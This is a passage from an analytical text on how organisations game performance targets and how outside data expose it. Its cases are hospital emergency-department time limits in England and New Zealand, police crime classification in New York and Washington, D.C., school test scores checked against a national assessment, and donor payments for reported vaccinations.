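Gruber and colleagues tested this with characteristics that emergency doctors cannot change. The two groups were similar in age and in how often they had arrived by ambulance, but differed in sex and previous illness. Patients who left sooner had scores for previous illness about 4 per cent higher. This difference should make the study understate the fall in deaths, since the faster group was in slightly worse health to begin with. When the researchers used all these characteristics together to predict each patient's risk of death, they found no significant difference in predicted risk between the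 groups.

This is reassuring, but the characteristics explain only about 6 per cent of the variation in deaths. A doctor at the bedside knows much more, such as whether a patient is getting worse. Gruber and colleagues reply that doctors had little opportunity to choose between patients, because in a typical hour only three or four patients in a department were approaching the limit, and about as many doctors were on duty. That makes deliberate selection less likely, but it does not account for patients who stayed late because their condition was complicated.

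Changing a recorded departure time does not affect whether a patient survives, and the death records came from a separate source, so false times could distort the mortality estimate only if staff changed the times of patients who were unusually likely to survive. Gruber and colleagues looked at the last digits of the recorded times, which should be spread evenly if nobody tampers with them, and concluded that staff had probably miscoded fewer than 1 per cent. They add that 23 per cent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12, which would be strange if hospitals could easily meet it by altering records. The digit test would not detect false times that staff had carefully varied.

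Even if all the assumptions hold, the 14 per cent is only an estimate of the short-run effect of removing the four-hour limit while hospitals keep the same staff, computer systems and funding. It is not the effect of the whole policy since 2004, because emergency departments had different staffing and technology before the target, and the study does not measure how those changes affected patients.

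### Thirteen years after the rule

The timing of this research matters as much as its result. Gruber and colleagues released the first version in March 2018, more than 13 years after the rule took effect, and published the journal version in 2023. The first version estimated that waiting times fell by 19 minutes for affected patients, compared with 21 in the journal version. Both estimated a 14 per cent fall in deaths. All the visits they studied took place after the government had relaxed the target to 95 per cent.

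The study provides good evidence that the target saved lives despite being gamed, but the findings came too late to correct the target or deter gaming in the early years.

The independent register of deaths existed throughout, but it was of limited use for judging this target until somebody could match it to good data on how long each patient had spent in the emergency department. Hospitals recorded those data themselves, and national records of emergency visits were less complete before 2011.

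### New Zealand's six-hour target

In 2009 New Zealand required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95 per cent of emergency patients within six hours. The health ministry published the results every three months, but nobody independently audited the times. The pressure on managers came informally from the health minister and was milder than in England.

Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, measured how much gaming varied between four hospitals and over time. They used records of visits from 2007 to 2012 and 68 interviews with staff, and looked for three signs of gaming.

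One sign was too many round numbers. Among patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes, about 10 per cent should have a stay of exactly 360, the longest that still met the target. At Hospital 2 the figure reached 24 per cent in 2011. Another sign was a spike just before the limit among patients admitted to wards:

spike = a − (b + c) ÷ 2

Here a is the percentage of these patients who left in the last 15 minutes before the limit, and b and c are the percentages who left in the 15 minutes before and after that. If 9 per cent left in the last 15 minutes, 4 per cent in the period before and 2 per cent in the period after, the spike would be 6 percentage points. In 2009 only Hospital 2 had a visible spike, and it was small. By 2012 the spike was about 4 points at three of the hospitals and more than 8 at Hospital 1.

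The remaining sign was a large number of visits shorter than 15 minutes. When family doctors referred patients, Hospital 4 sent them straight to a short-stay ward but still counted them as emergency department visits. Sending them there was reasonable medical practice, but counting them added patients who were almost certain to meet the target.

| Hospital | Within six hours, April–June 2009 | Within six hours, October–December 2012 | Stays of exactly 360 minutes, 2011–12 | Spike before six hours, 2011–12 | Very short stays, 2011–12 |
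|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7% | 94.9% | Very high | Very high | None |
| 2 | 78.7% | 96.2% | Moderate | Moderate | None |
| 3 | 62.6% | 84.8% | Moderate | Moderate | None |
| 4 | 55.5% | 97.8% | Very high | Moderate | Very high |

Very short visits made up 24 per cent of Hospital 4's total in 2012, but even if all of them were padding, they would not explain why the hospital met the target. Removing that share from the result for the end of 2012 still leaves about 97.1 per cent of the remaining patients within six hours. Padding raises the result more at a hospital with many late patients than at one with few. Other gaming, including false departure times, could still have contributed to the 97.1 per cent.

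Staff at all four hospitals described stopping the clock early by recording patients who were still in the department as having left. One member of staff at Hospital 2 called the practice "quite unsafe". Hospitals also moved patients who had been in the department for close to six hours into short-stay wards, and this became more common as they built or expanded these wards.

The two hospitals with the most gaming differed in most other ways. Hospital 1 served a small urban area and spent little on meeting the target. Its chief executive put intense pressure on emergency staff, who had few ways to meet the target without gaming. Hospital 4 was in a large city and spent five times as much per visit. Its senior managers supported the target across the whole hospital, and much of the gaming came from how they used the new short-stay ward. Hospital 3 had less gaming but missed the target by a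 wide margin. Its managers applied less pressure, and some staff refused to falsify times. Tenbensel and colleagues conclude that the strategies of senior managers mattered more than the honesty of doctors and nurses.

The New Zealand researchers treat a spike in departures before the time limit as indirect evidence of gaming, whereas Gruber and colleagues treat most of the English spike as a real change in when patients left. Both can be right, because a patient may leave the department sooner but go to a short-stay ward for no medical reason. An overseer cannot tell from a spike alone whether patients benefited, but in England death records helped to answer that question.

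According to Tenbensel and colleagues, the real improvements in New Zealand came mainly in the first 18 months, before gaming intensified. They think these gains would have been unlikely without the target. If they are right, hospitals improved at first even though nobody independently checked their times, and the lack of checks did more harm later, when hospitals had used up the easier improvements and had new wards to move patients into.

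They recommend independent verification of the times. They suggest that governments unwilling to pay for this monitor the spikes and round numbers, and change the measure if it shows signs of becoming less useful after two or three years. Monitoring is cheap because it uses data that hospitals already submit. But the check on round numbers would probably stop working once staff knew about it, since they could record a false time of 357 minutes as easily as one of 360.

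## Police crime figures and counts kept by others

Police officers can improve a crime figure by classifying the same event differently, whereas emergency department staff who want a better waiting time have to move the patient or enter a false time. The officer who attends decides which offence took place, a supervisor approves the report, and senior officers judge the local commander by the totals. Classification is often difficult even for honest officers, because witnesses lie and new evidence turns up later, so a false classification is easy to defend as a matter of judgement.

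Some crimes also appear in records that the police do not keep. A murder produces a death certificate, and a stolen car often produces an insurance claim. Such records support most of the fall in crime that New York's police reported after 1990. Since 2025, they have also featured in a dispute over police figures in Washington, D.C.

### CompStat and the pressure on commanders

The New York City Police Department adopted a management system called CompStat in 1994. Analysts mapped serious crimes, the department concentrated patrols where the most occurred, and senior officers questioned local commanders about crime in their areas. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) lists the system's four principles: accurate and timely information, rapid deployment, effective tactics, and follow-up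 that holds commanders accountable. This accountability gives commanders a reason to make the crime figures less accurate.

CompStat can have this effect without a fixed target. Commanders have to explain every rise in crime in front of colleagues, so they have much the same reason to want a low figure as a hospital manager with a target. They can lower the figure by preventing crime or by downgrading it, which means recording an offence as a less serious one.

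The criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman surveyed retired New York police commanders, some of whom said they knew of unethical changes to crime reports. After whistleblowers made similar allegations, the department commissioned an independent review, which in 2013 recommended stronger internal oversight. The retired commanders' testimony is good evidence that crimes were downgraded, but it doesn't reliably show how much this lowered the city's totals.

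Downgrading offences is unlikely to explain all of the fall in New York's police crime figures. Police reported 84 per cent fewer robberies in 2009 than in 1990. If the true number had stayed the same, officers would have been hiding more than four out of every five robberies by 2009.

### Zimring's comparison with other records

In *The City that Became Safe*, the criminologist Zimring (2011) looked for non-police counts of the same crimes. He found them for two of the seven offences in the main American crime index.

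Health departments record all deaths and report separately on those that the police would class as murder. Over the 19 years in which the police reported an 82 per cent fall in homicide, the two sets of annual figures had a correlation of .999, where 1 would be perfect. A high correlation alone would not rule out misreporting, because the police could have created a false fall by hiding a steadily growing share of killings, and the correlation could still have been close to 1. Zimring reports that the two counts agreed almost perfectly in each year, which is stronger evidence against misreporting.

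For car theft he obtained insurance claim records from two industry data bureaus. The more complete set showed a fall of just over 90 per cent after allowing for population, against 94 per cent in the police figures. For every 100 thefts in 1990, that leaves 6 in 2009 by the police figures and nearly 10 by the insurance figures. If both sources covered the same share of thefts in 1990 and the insurers' later figure is right, the police were missing more than a third of thefts in 2009. Changes in how many owners insured their cars could also explain the gap.

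The insurance data may not be fully independent either. If an insurer wants a police report before it pays, an officer who talks a victim out of reporting a theft keeps it out of both the police and insurance counts. But the prospect of payment also gives the victim a good reason to insist on a report.

Robbery has no outside count of this kind, so Zimring used killings during robberies as an indirect check. Suppose that 1 robbery in 100 ends in a death, so a city with 1,000 robberies has 10 such deaths. If the police later report 160 robberies, a fall of 84 per cent, but have hidden another 160, there should be about 3 deaths, a fall of only about 70 per cent. In New York, other robberies fell by 84 per cent and killings during robberies fell by more, so there is no sign that the police hid a large number of robberies.

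This check assumes that robberies remained about as deadly as before. If fewer robbers carried guns or surgeons saved more of the wounded, deaths could fall faster than robberies, and some robberies could still be hidden. Both counts also come from the police. *How New York City Beat Crime*, a Scientific American article that presents the argument for general readers, explains that local precincts report ordinary robberies, while a citywide police office reports killings. That office is at least separate from the precincts, and killings are harder to conceal. The article adds that surveys of victims confirmed the falls in robbery and burglary.

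Zimring offers no outside check on the remaining three crimes, which are rape, assault and larceny (theft without force or a break-in). Assault is especially easy to downgrade because its seriousness depends on details the officer writes down, such as the weapon and the injury.

### Whether CompStat reduced crime

Evidence that crime fell does not show that CompStat reduced it. About half of New York's fall was part of a national decline that Zimring could not tie to any particular local cause. To estimate the effect of policing, he compared the fall in New York with the median fall in the other nine of the ten largest American cities. He left Manhattan out of New York's figure because its population had changed.

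On this measure, New York did better than the other cities by 21 to 32 per cent of the 1990 level for robbery, burglary and car theft, but by only 2 per cent for larceny and 4 per cent for assault. Zimring takes this pattern as a sign that police had most effect on crimes in the street. It is also some evidence against widespread downgrading, since assaults would be easy to downgrade and New York's advantage there was tiny. But the pattern also fits with officers recording burglaries and robberies as larceny, which would have lowered the burglary and robbery figures and raised the larceny figure. The victim surveys and the counts of killings during robberies make it unlikely that such misrecording explains most of New York's advantage.

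Even if policing caused the advantage, CompStat was only one of several changes. The city also hired thousands of officers, concentrated patrols on small high-crime areas, closed public drug markets and greatly increased street stops. New York's lead over other cities was 21 per cent while the force grew by half, and 21 per cent again in the later period when the force shrank by 19 per cent. Zimring rates the concentrated patrols and the action against drug markets as effective. He calls CompStat only "probably effective", because it was new and had no record of success in other cities.

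His comparison, published in 2011, confirmed the murder figures. The records were easier to use than those for England's emergency departments, where researchers had to link each death to a hospital visit. Anyone could check the murder figures by comparing two annual totals.

### The dispute in Washington, D.C.

When Washington's Metropolitan Police Department began adopting parts of CompStat in 2002, it had a Staff Review Unit. The unit's examiners worked outside the patrol command and compared the classification of each crime with the officer's written account. They could send a report back for correction, and one member of the unit had the final say in disputes. The department disbanded the unit around 2013 and did not replace it.

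Violence in Washington, D.C., rose sharply in 2023 and then fell. According to police figures, violent crime was 35 per cent lower in 2024 than in 2023, and homicides were 32 per cent lower. In May 2025 the police department put a district commander, Michael Pulliam, on leave over suspicious changes to crime data, which he denied making. On 11 August President Trump declared a crime emergency and took temporary control of the department. He later accused the department of issuing "phony crime stats".

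The Republican majority on the US House Oversight Committee then interviewed Pulliam's fellow commanders and one who was suspended. Its report, *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), published on 14 December, accuses the police chief, Pamela Smith, of pressing commanders to lower the figures in a daily public report that covers only nine serious offences. Commanders had to attend crime briefings twice a week in person and three more times by video. One recalled wanting to say "I swear I did not commit them" when having to explain a run of about 13 robberies.

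The commanders testified that Smith also wanted to be told about any crime that would enter the public figures, before officers classified it. One commander reported a shooting in which nobody was hit as an assault with a dangerous weapon, which the daily report includes. Superiors replied that it was endangerment with a firearm, which the report leaves out. Another commander found that officers had recorded a break-in and a missing television as unlawful entry and theft. The commander accepted that both labels were technically correct but said the proper one was burglary. The daily report does not count unlawful entries as burglaries, so labelling break-ins this way could make burglary appear to fall.

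The federal prosecutor for Washington, Jeanine Pirro, ran a separate investigation. Newsday (2025) reported that her office reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports, interviewed more than 50 witnesses and concluded that a "significant number" of reports understated the crime. Neither investigation found grounds for criminal charges. Smith, who had already announced her resignation, denied that anyone had manipulated the figures during her tenure.

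Mayor Muriel Bowser answered with figures that are harder to downgrade. Homicides had fallen by 31 per cent in 2025, from 181 to 125, with two weeks of the year left. Hospital data showed 33 per cent fewer firearm injuries in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. She also complained that 20 of the report's 22 long quotations about Smith's management came from only two officials.

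Five days after the majority published its report, the House Oversight Committee Democrats published their own, *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025). It quotes the same commanders, all of whom had testified that crime was well below its 2023 level. Some denied any pressure to misclassify crimes. One pointed out that a commander who hid crimes would lose officers to other districts. This gives commanders a reason to report accurately when the department uses the same figures to deploy patrols.

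According to the House Oversight Committee Democrats, a leaked draft from Pirro's office listed only six misclassified cases of firearm endangerment, none of which should have been recorded as assault with a dangerous weapon. They say it also listed ten aggravated assaults that should have been recorded that way. Those numbers weaken the claim that officers used the new firearm offence to hide many assaults, but they do not cover burglary, robbery or theft. The committee's majority had not released the full interviews, so outsiders could read only the passages each party had chosen.

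### Discipline and the inspector general

The police department's own investigators finished a 554-page report in the spring of 2026. According to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting*, it accuses several officials of pressing officers to classify violent assaults, robberies and thefts as lesser offences, and others of improperly editing reports. The investigators criticised Smith's treatment of her staff but did not find that she personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime.

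In May the department put 13 officials on leave and gave them notice of proposed discipline. "No one was fired," the interim chief said, according to WTOP's *Multiple high-ranking DC police leaders placed on leave after crime stats probe*. A lawyer for one of the accused told Gathright and Davies that some managers had changed reports only to correct mistakes (*Multiple D.C. police leaders face firing, some tied to crime stats probe*). By late July two of the 13 had left the department and the other 11 were still on leave.

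The D.C. Office of the Inspector General, which Bowser had asked to investigate, reported on 28 July that it had found a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" in the department's controls over crime reporting between 2015 and 2025. The office did not test whether past figures were accurate. The Associated Press noted that the report did not indicate fraud or intent, though some staff told the inspectors that supervisors had influenced classifications to fit the trends they wanted.

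The inspectors explain how false classifications could have gone unnoticed. Authorised users of the records system could change the offence on an approved report without a second approval and without alerting the officer who wrote it. The system logged every edit, but nobody was responsible for routinely reading the logs. The division in charge of identifying risks had never examined the accuracy of crime reporting, even after outside investigations had begun. Senior managers might therefore have been unable to tell an honest correction from a deliberate downgrade.

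The inspectors recommended that the department compare emergency calls, which a separate city agency answers, with the resulting crime reports. This would have given the department a check from outside its own records. In an example they gave from August 2025, a supervisor mistakenly thought three burglary calls were connected and had them recorded as one event. A dispatcher questioned this, and staff corrected the record.

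The department agreed to rebuild an independent review unit but would not include the calls in its reviews. It argued that operators use broad categories and rely on a brief conversation, so officers at the scene will often classify an incident differently. The inspectors replied that a difference in category need not count as an error, and that a comparison could still find calls missing entirely from the crime figures. Their reply is convincing, because a review of written reports cannot find crimes that were never written up.

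### How false classifications and a real fall can coexist

Suppose a city has 1,000 serious assaults in one year and 800 in the next. Officers classify every assault correctly in the first year, but in the second they put one in ten into a category the department does not publish. The published count drops to 720, so the city announces a fall of 28 per cent. That figure is false, but assaults did fall, by 20 per cent.

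The evidence from Washington fits this description better than either party's account. For its article *Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data* (2025), FactCheck.org asked independent analysts about the city's figures. One of them, Jeff Asher, called the murder figures "very reliable" because they closely followed two outside sources, the Gun Violence Archive and the city health department's data on firearm injuries. But he thought the police website probably overstated the overall decline in crime. He also doubted that a single commander was responsible, since the reported fall in robberies was fairly even across the city.

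Asher saw no similar problem in the figures that the department sent to the Federal Bureau of Investigation. Both sets of figures come from reports written by the same officers, so the federal figures are not independent, but they follow different rules. The city's website counts only the most serious offence in an incident and publishes nine types of crime. The federal system counts up to ten offences per incident and covers dozens of types. An assault moved into a category that the city does not publish may therefore still appear in the federal count.

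Different counting rules also produce gaps between honest counts, so an overseer who treated every gap as evidence of cheating would accuse many honest departments. For 2025 the city counted 126 homicides and the federal system 116, and the inspector general considers both correct. Assault figures disagree much more. Another research group, the Council on Criminal Justice, omits a city's figure for an offence if it differs from the federal figure by 25 per cent or more. In its mid-2025 report it could use the aggravated assault figures of only 23 of 42 cities.

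The hospital data are stronger evidence than the federal figures, but they also have limits. The health department is independent of the police, though not of the mayor, who was using its data to defend the police. More importantly, hospital data cover only shootings in which someone is hit. Nobody was hit in the commander's disputed case, so it would not appear in hospital or death records. Sensors that detect gunfire could help with such cases, but the police publish the sensor data themselves.

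Counts of deaths and injuries therefore give good reason to reject the claim that violence in Washington was getting worse in 2025. They cannot show how much burglary or unarmed robbery had fallen, and the worst allegations of misreporting concern offences that rarely put anyone in hospital. These outside counts were available within weeks, but they covered too few kinds of crime to expose downgrading or settle the dispute over other offences.

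### Asking victims in England and Wales

The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which is separate from police records, covers many of these missing offences. It asks a large sample of residents whether they have been victims of crime in the past year, including crimes they never reported. If an officer records a burglary as a lesser offence, or does not record it at all, this changes the police figure but not the survey figure. When police figures fall much faster than survey figures for the same offences, misrecording by police is one possible reason.

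The police figures needed such a check. In 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the figures' "National Statistics" status, a mark of quality, because of doubts about their reliability. That year the police inspectorate also found that forces were failing to record many of the crimes the public reported.

The survey cannot count murders, and it misses crimes against businesses. It also needs many respondents to measure small changes. If 2 per cent of households are burgled in a year, an overseer would need to survey about 2,300 households each year to be fairly sure of detecting a fall to 1 per cent, but about 73,000 to detect a fall to 1.8 per cent, by the formula used earlier for surgical deaths. A national survey can therefore test a claim that burglary has halved across the country. It is of little use for judging the commander of one police district, who has the strongest reason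 to downgrade crimes, because the sample may include at most a few thousand households from that district.

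## School tests and vaccination counts checked by outside surveys

In the United States, state governments judge each school by its pupils' scores on a state test. The federal government checks what pupils have learned by giving a different test to a sample of them, with no rewards or penalties for the results. Household surveys have provided a similar check on vaccination figures in poorer countries, whose governments received aid money for each extra child they reported as vaccinated.

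### Why a second test reveals drilling

A school test covers only part of a subject, and teachers may be able to guess which part. In the 1990s Texas published its test questions after each sitting and set very similar ones the next year. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) consider it plausible that many schools spent a lot of class time practising these kinds of question.

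Such drilling is output distortion. When staff in Atlanta corrected their pupils' answer sheets, investigators could look for the alterations, but drilling leaves none because the pupils really do answer more questions correctly. Suppose a maths course contains 1,000 skills and the state test always draws on the same 200. At first, pupils know half of the tested skills and half of the rest. Teachers then concentrate on the 200 until pupils know 80 per cent of them, while knowledge of the other 800 falls to 45 per cent. The score on the state test rises from 50 to 80 per cent. On a test that drew on all 1,000 skills, it would rise only from 50 to 52 per cent.

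The National Assessment of Educational Progress is the nearest thing the United States has to that broader test. A national panel of experts decides what it should cover. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the full set can be much longer than one child could finish. People outside the schools choose which ones take part, and trained administrators give the test instead of the class teacher. The assessment produces results for the country, the states and some large cities, but not for individual pupils or schools.

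A school therefore gains nothing by teaching to the outside survey's test. Kentucky's 1998 sample for fourth-grade reading had about 2,700 pupils, aged nine or ten. If one school had supplied 25 of them and drilled each to score 10 points higher, the state's average would have risen by less than a tenth of a point, and nobody would have known which school was responsible.

Because the assessment does not report results for individual schools, an overseer also cannot use it to find out which schools are drilling. Pupils have no particular reason to try hard on it. Klein and colleagues argue that any lack of effort should matter little for trends, because it is probably about the same each year.

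### Kentucky's reading scores

In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a state test with rewards and penalties for schools. Koretz and Barron examined its results in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information* (1998). Researchers usually express score gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary, to compare tests with different scales. As a benchmark, Klein and colleagues cite a gain of about 0.25 standard deviations in reading when Tennessee put young children in small classes instead of large ones.

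Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores in Kentucky rose by about 0.75 standard deviations on the state's own test but fell slightly on the national assessment. Maths scores improved on both tests, but the gains on the state test were about four times as large.

Kentucky's teachers gave a similar account. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) describes a survey in which they gave test preparation and familiarity with the test much more credit for the early gains than they gave to better knowledge or skills. They had little reason to belittle their own results, which makes their answers more credible. According to White (1997), in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*, the state still announced progress, reporting gains in every subject and at every level of schooling that year, with the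 largest in reading and maths.

CRESST (2003), a research centre on educational testing, warns that even meaningful gains on one test will carry over only partly to another, because the tests serve different purposes. It considers a simple comparison of trends useful only when the gap between them is very large. The gap in Kentucky's reading scores is easily large enough, but a state whose scores rose by 0.3 on its own test and 0.2 on the national assessment would be a doubtful case.

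The national assessment has weaknesses too. Schools can leave out some pupils with disabilities or limited English, and leaving out more weak readers raises the average even if nobody reads better. Kentucky's fourth-grade reading average rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, a gain of 5.9 points with a standard error of 2.1. Wise re-analysed the results and reports that the excluded share grew from 3.9 to 8.9 per cent of the weighted sample.

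If the additional 5 per cent had scored 40 points below the others, including them would have lowered the 1998 average by about 2 points and cut the gain to 3.8, too small to distinguish from chance with that standard error. Wise estimated the real effect from the state test, which Kentucky had given to all its fourth-graders, including those left out of the national assessment. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reported that the re-analysis upheld the original gain.

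The re-analysis corrected the outside check using the state test, which the outside check was meant to verify. It used the state test only to compare excluded pupils with similar pupils in the same year, so drilling that raised everybody's score would not greatly affect the comparison. It would be a problem if schools had drilled the excluded pupils much more or much less than the rest.

### Texas and Chicago

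Texas reported such large gains on its state tests that people called them the "Texas miracle". From 1994 to 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by between 0.31 and 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. Klein and colleagues found that gains on the national assessment were 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for black and Hispanic pupils, similar to those in the rest of the country. The exception was fourth-grade maths, where Texas improved considerably faster than the nation on the national assessment, though still by less than on its own test.

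The gap between white and black pupils narrowed greatly on the state test but widened slightly on the national one. Schools with many poor pupils may have drilled more for the state test, which would raise those pupils' scores on it without teaching them much else. The state test may also have been so easy that the best pupils were already near full marks. Their scores could then hardly rise, and other pupils would appear to catch up.

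Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Pupils who did well on the state maths test tended to do well on another maths test, with a correlation of 0.46. Averaging scores by school normally strengthens such a correlation because individual luck cancels out. But the correlation between school averages was only 0.02, so a school's average on the state test was almost useless for predicting its average on the other maths test. Among the three added tests, the school-level correlations were between 0.71 and 0.88. The 20 schools were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues decline to generalise from them, but they recommend that states occasionally give an outside test to check their own.

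Another team at RAND had praised Texas months earlier. It had compared states' results on the national assessment, allowing for pupils' backgrounds, and found Texas ahead of most. The gains on the state test may still have been exaggerated, since Texas pupils could be doing better than similar pupils elsewhere without having improved nearly as much as the state claimed. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* notes that the critical paper appeared two weeks before the presidential election of 2000, in which the Texas governor, George W. Bush, was a candidate.

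In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), the economist Brian Jacob examined a policy that Chicago introduced in 1996–97, which penalised schools and held back pupils for low scores. Reading and maths scores on the test used to decide these penalties rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other large Midwestern cities. But younger pupils did no better on a separate state test that carried no penalties. Jacob also looked at individual questions and concluded that the gains came from skills specific to the test and from pupils trying harder.

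### Real gains in mathematics

The national assessment can also confirm an improvement. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required every state to test pupils annually, publish the results and penalise schools that fell short. Because the law applied nationwide, researchers had no states without it for comparison.

Dee and Jacob (2011), in *The impact of no Child Left Behind on student achievement*, got round this by using the fact that some states already had similar systems. The law changed little there, whereas it was new to the others. Dee and Jacob first projected each group's scores on the national assessment from its trend before the law, and then compared how far the two groups departed from those projections:

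effect = (A₁ − P₁) − (A₀ − P₀)

A is the actual average score after the law, and P is the projected one. The subscript 1 marks the states new to such a system, and 0 marks the states that already had one. Suppose the new states were projected to average 230 and actually averaged 240, while the others were projected to average 233 and actually averaged 236. The new states exceeded their projection by 10 points and the others by 3, so the estimated effect of the law is 7 points. Subtracting the 3 removes the effect of anything that raised scores everywhere, such as a stronger economy.

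The method assumes that nothing else affected one group of states much more than the other at the same time. The projections rest on only the few rounds of the assessment that took place before 2002. If the law also improved schools in the states that already had a system, the estimate would be too low.

Dee and Jacob found that by 2007 No Child Left Behind had raised fourth-grade maths scores by 0.23 standard deviations, close to the effect of small classes in Tennessee. They also found some improvement in eighth-grade maths, particularly among low achievers, but no evidence of improvement in fourth-grade reading. In a companion study, *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (2010), they report that the maths gains were largest among younger pupils from disadvantaged backgrounds.

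These results suggest that targets in schools led to some real learning as well as drilling. Many teachers probably taught to the state tests, but pupils in the newly affected states also improved in maths on a test that nobody had a reason to teach to. Kentucky and Texas also had some real gains in maths alongside the exaggerated ones.

### From test scores to earnings

Even a test with no stakes is only an indirect measure of how well schooling serves pupils later in life. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), Deming, Cohodes and colleagues therefore followed 887,713 Texas pupils who started high school between 1995 and 1999. They linked school records to state records of college attendance and of wages at about age 25.

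Texas rated each high school by the tenth-grade exam pass rate of its lowest-scoring ethnic or income group. To avoid the lowest rating, "Low-Performing", a school needed a pass rate of at least 25 per cent in 1995, and this minimum rose by 5 points a year. A school with an expected pass rate of 35 per cent was therefore safe in 1995, had about an even chance of avoiding the rating in 1997 and was at serious risk of receiving it by 1998. Deming and colleagues compared pupils at the same school in years when it was safe and years when it was at risk, adjusting for their backgrounds and earlier scores. They made a similar comparison for schools close to the "Recognized" rating, which required a pass rate of 70 to 80 per cent, depending on the year.

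Pupils who had failed an exam in eighth grade fared very differently under the two kinds of pressure:

| Outcome for pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam | School at risk of the lowest rating | School close to the higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |
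| Newly in special education by tenth grade | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |

These pupils earned about $14,000 a year on average, so the gain was about 2 per cent and the loss about 5 per cent. Across all pupils in schools at risk of the lowest rating, the increase in earnings was $141 and not statistically significant.

Deming and colleagues attribute the difference to which response was easiest for each kind of school. Schools at risk of the lowest rating were large and had many failing pupils, so they could escape it only by teaching maths better to a lot of them. Their pupils completed more maths courses, including some beyond the level of the exam. Schools near the higher rating were smaller and had few failing pupils. They could raise their pass rate by classifying some of these pupils as needing special education, because the state did not count such pupils' scores. Pupils classified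 this way also no longer had to pass the exam to graduate, and low scorers at these schools completed fewer maths courses. When the researchers controlled for special education status, they no longer found harm to college attendance and earnings, which supports their explanation but does not prove it.

This harm barely showed in test scores. In the main analysis, low scorers at schools near the higher rating did about as well on the tenth-grade maths exam as similar pupils in other years, yet they later earned $748 less. Earnings are also hard for a school to manipulate, and they are closer than test scores to what parents and governments hope schooling will achieve. But earnings don't reflect much of the purpose of schooling, and the Texas records omit anyone who moved to another state.

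Using earnings as the outcome means waiting years for results. Pupils who started high school in 1995 did not reach the age at which Deming and colleagues measured their earnings until 2006. By then, Texas had replaced the exam, and Congress had used the Texas system as a template for No Child Left Behind. A school head in 1997 could not have used these data to judge whether that year's teaching was working. The study also compares only the effects of stronger and weaker pressure from the rating system. It could not estimate the effect of the whole system, because every public high school in Texas was subject to it.

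### Paying for reported vaccinations

Gavi is an alliance of governments, United Nations agencies and charities that finances vaccines for poorer countries. Soon after its founding in 2000, it began paying governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having received the third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A child who gets a third dose has come back to a clinic several times, so the figure is a reasonable sign of a working vaccination service.

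The figures came from the governments that received the money. Clinics tallied the doses they gave, and districts and ministries added up the tallies. Gavi commissioned audits, in which inspectors recounted the entries at a sample of clinics and compared them with the reported totals. Inspectors can detect a ministry adding children to the total this way, but not a clinic entering invented children in its own register.

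A household survey measures vaccination without using the clinics' records of doses. The Demographic and Health Surveys, which the United States funded in many countries from the 1980s, selected random districts or villages, then random households within each. Interviewers asked mothers of young children for each child's vaccination card and copied the dates. If there was no card, they asked which vaccines the child had received.

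This method has several sources of error. Mothers may forget a dose, especially the third of a series. Interviewers may be unable to reach places at war, where fewer children are likely to be vaccinated. Chance matters as well, and the margin of error for a survey of n children is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(D × p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share vaccinated, and D allows for children in the same village tending to be alike, which means ten of them provide less information than ten from different places. With 1,000 children, 70 per cent of them vaccinated and a typical D of 2, the margin of error is 4 percentage points either way, and for the change between two such surveys it is nearly 6 points. A single country could therefore raise its vaccination rate from 70 to 75 per cent without the surveys clearly showing the increase, though an average over dozens of countries is much more precise.

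None of these errors has any obvious connection with Gavi's money. Mothers who forget their children's vaccinations may make vaccination rates look too low in every survey, but a government's incentive to report more vaccinations does not make mothers forget more often.

In *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (2008), Lim and colleagues compared surveys from around the world with official figures. The surveys showed vaccination rising more slowly than governments had reported. In the countries that Gavi paid, the surveys implied far fewer additional vaccinated children than the governments had claimed, so Gavi had probably paid for many vaccinations that never took place. Lim and colleagues called for independent monitoring wherever donors pay by results.

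Clinics can overstate vaccination counts through carelessness as well as dishonesty. To test whether money played a part, *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) compares a vaccine that earned payments from Gavi with the measles vaccine, which did not. The same clinics gave both vaccines and kept both sets of records, so general carelessness should affect both counts similarly. In the African countries studied, official figures for the rewarded vaccine rose further above survey figures after the payments began, relative to measles. This suggests that the payments were a cause of the exaggeration.

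Sandefur and Glassman found a different problem in primary schools. Several African governments stopped charging fees and instead gave schools a grant for each pupil. Official enrolment then diverged from the number of children that household surveys found in school. The grants gave schools a reason to exaggerate enrolment, which misled the education ministry. With vaccinations, Sandefur and Glassman argue, governments misreported to foreign donors. A government that knows its clinics' figures are wrong can still plan sensibly, but a ministry that believes false enrolment figures may send teachers and money to the wrong places.

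The vaccination surveys came earlier than the evidence on Texas earnings. Many were available while Gavi was paying, so Gavi could have compared them with governments' reports before it sent the money. A survey every five years or so would have been too infrequent to set each annual payment, but Gavi could have used it to reclaim money or reduce later payments.

### Cuts to the surveys

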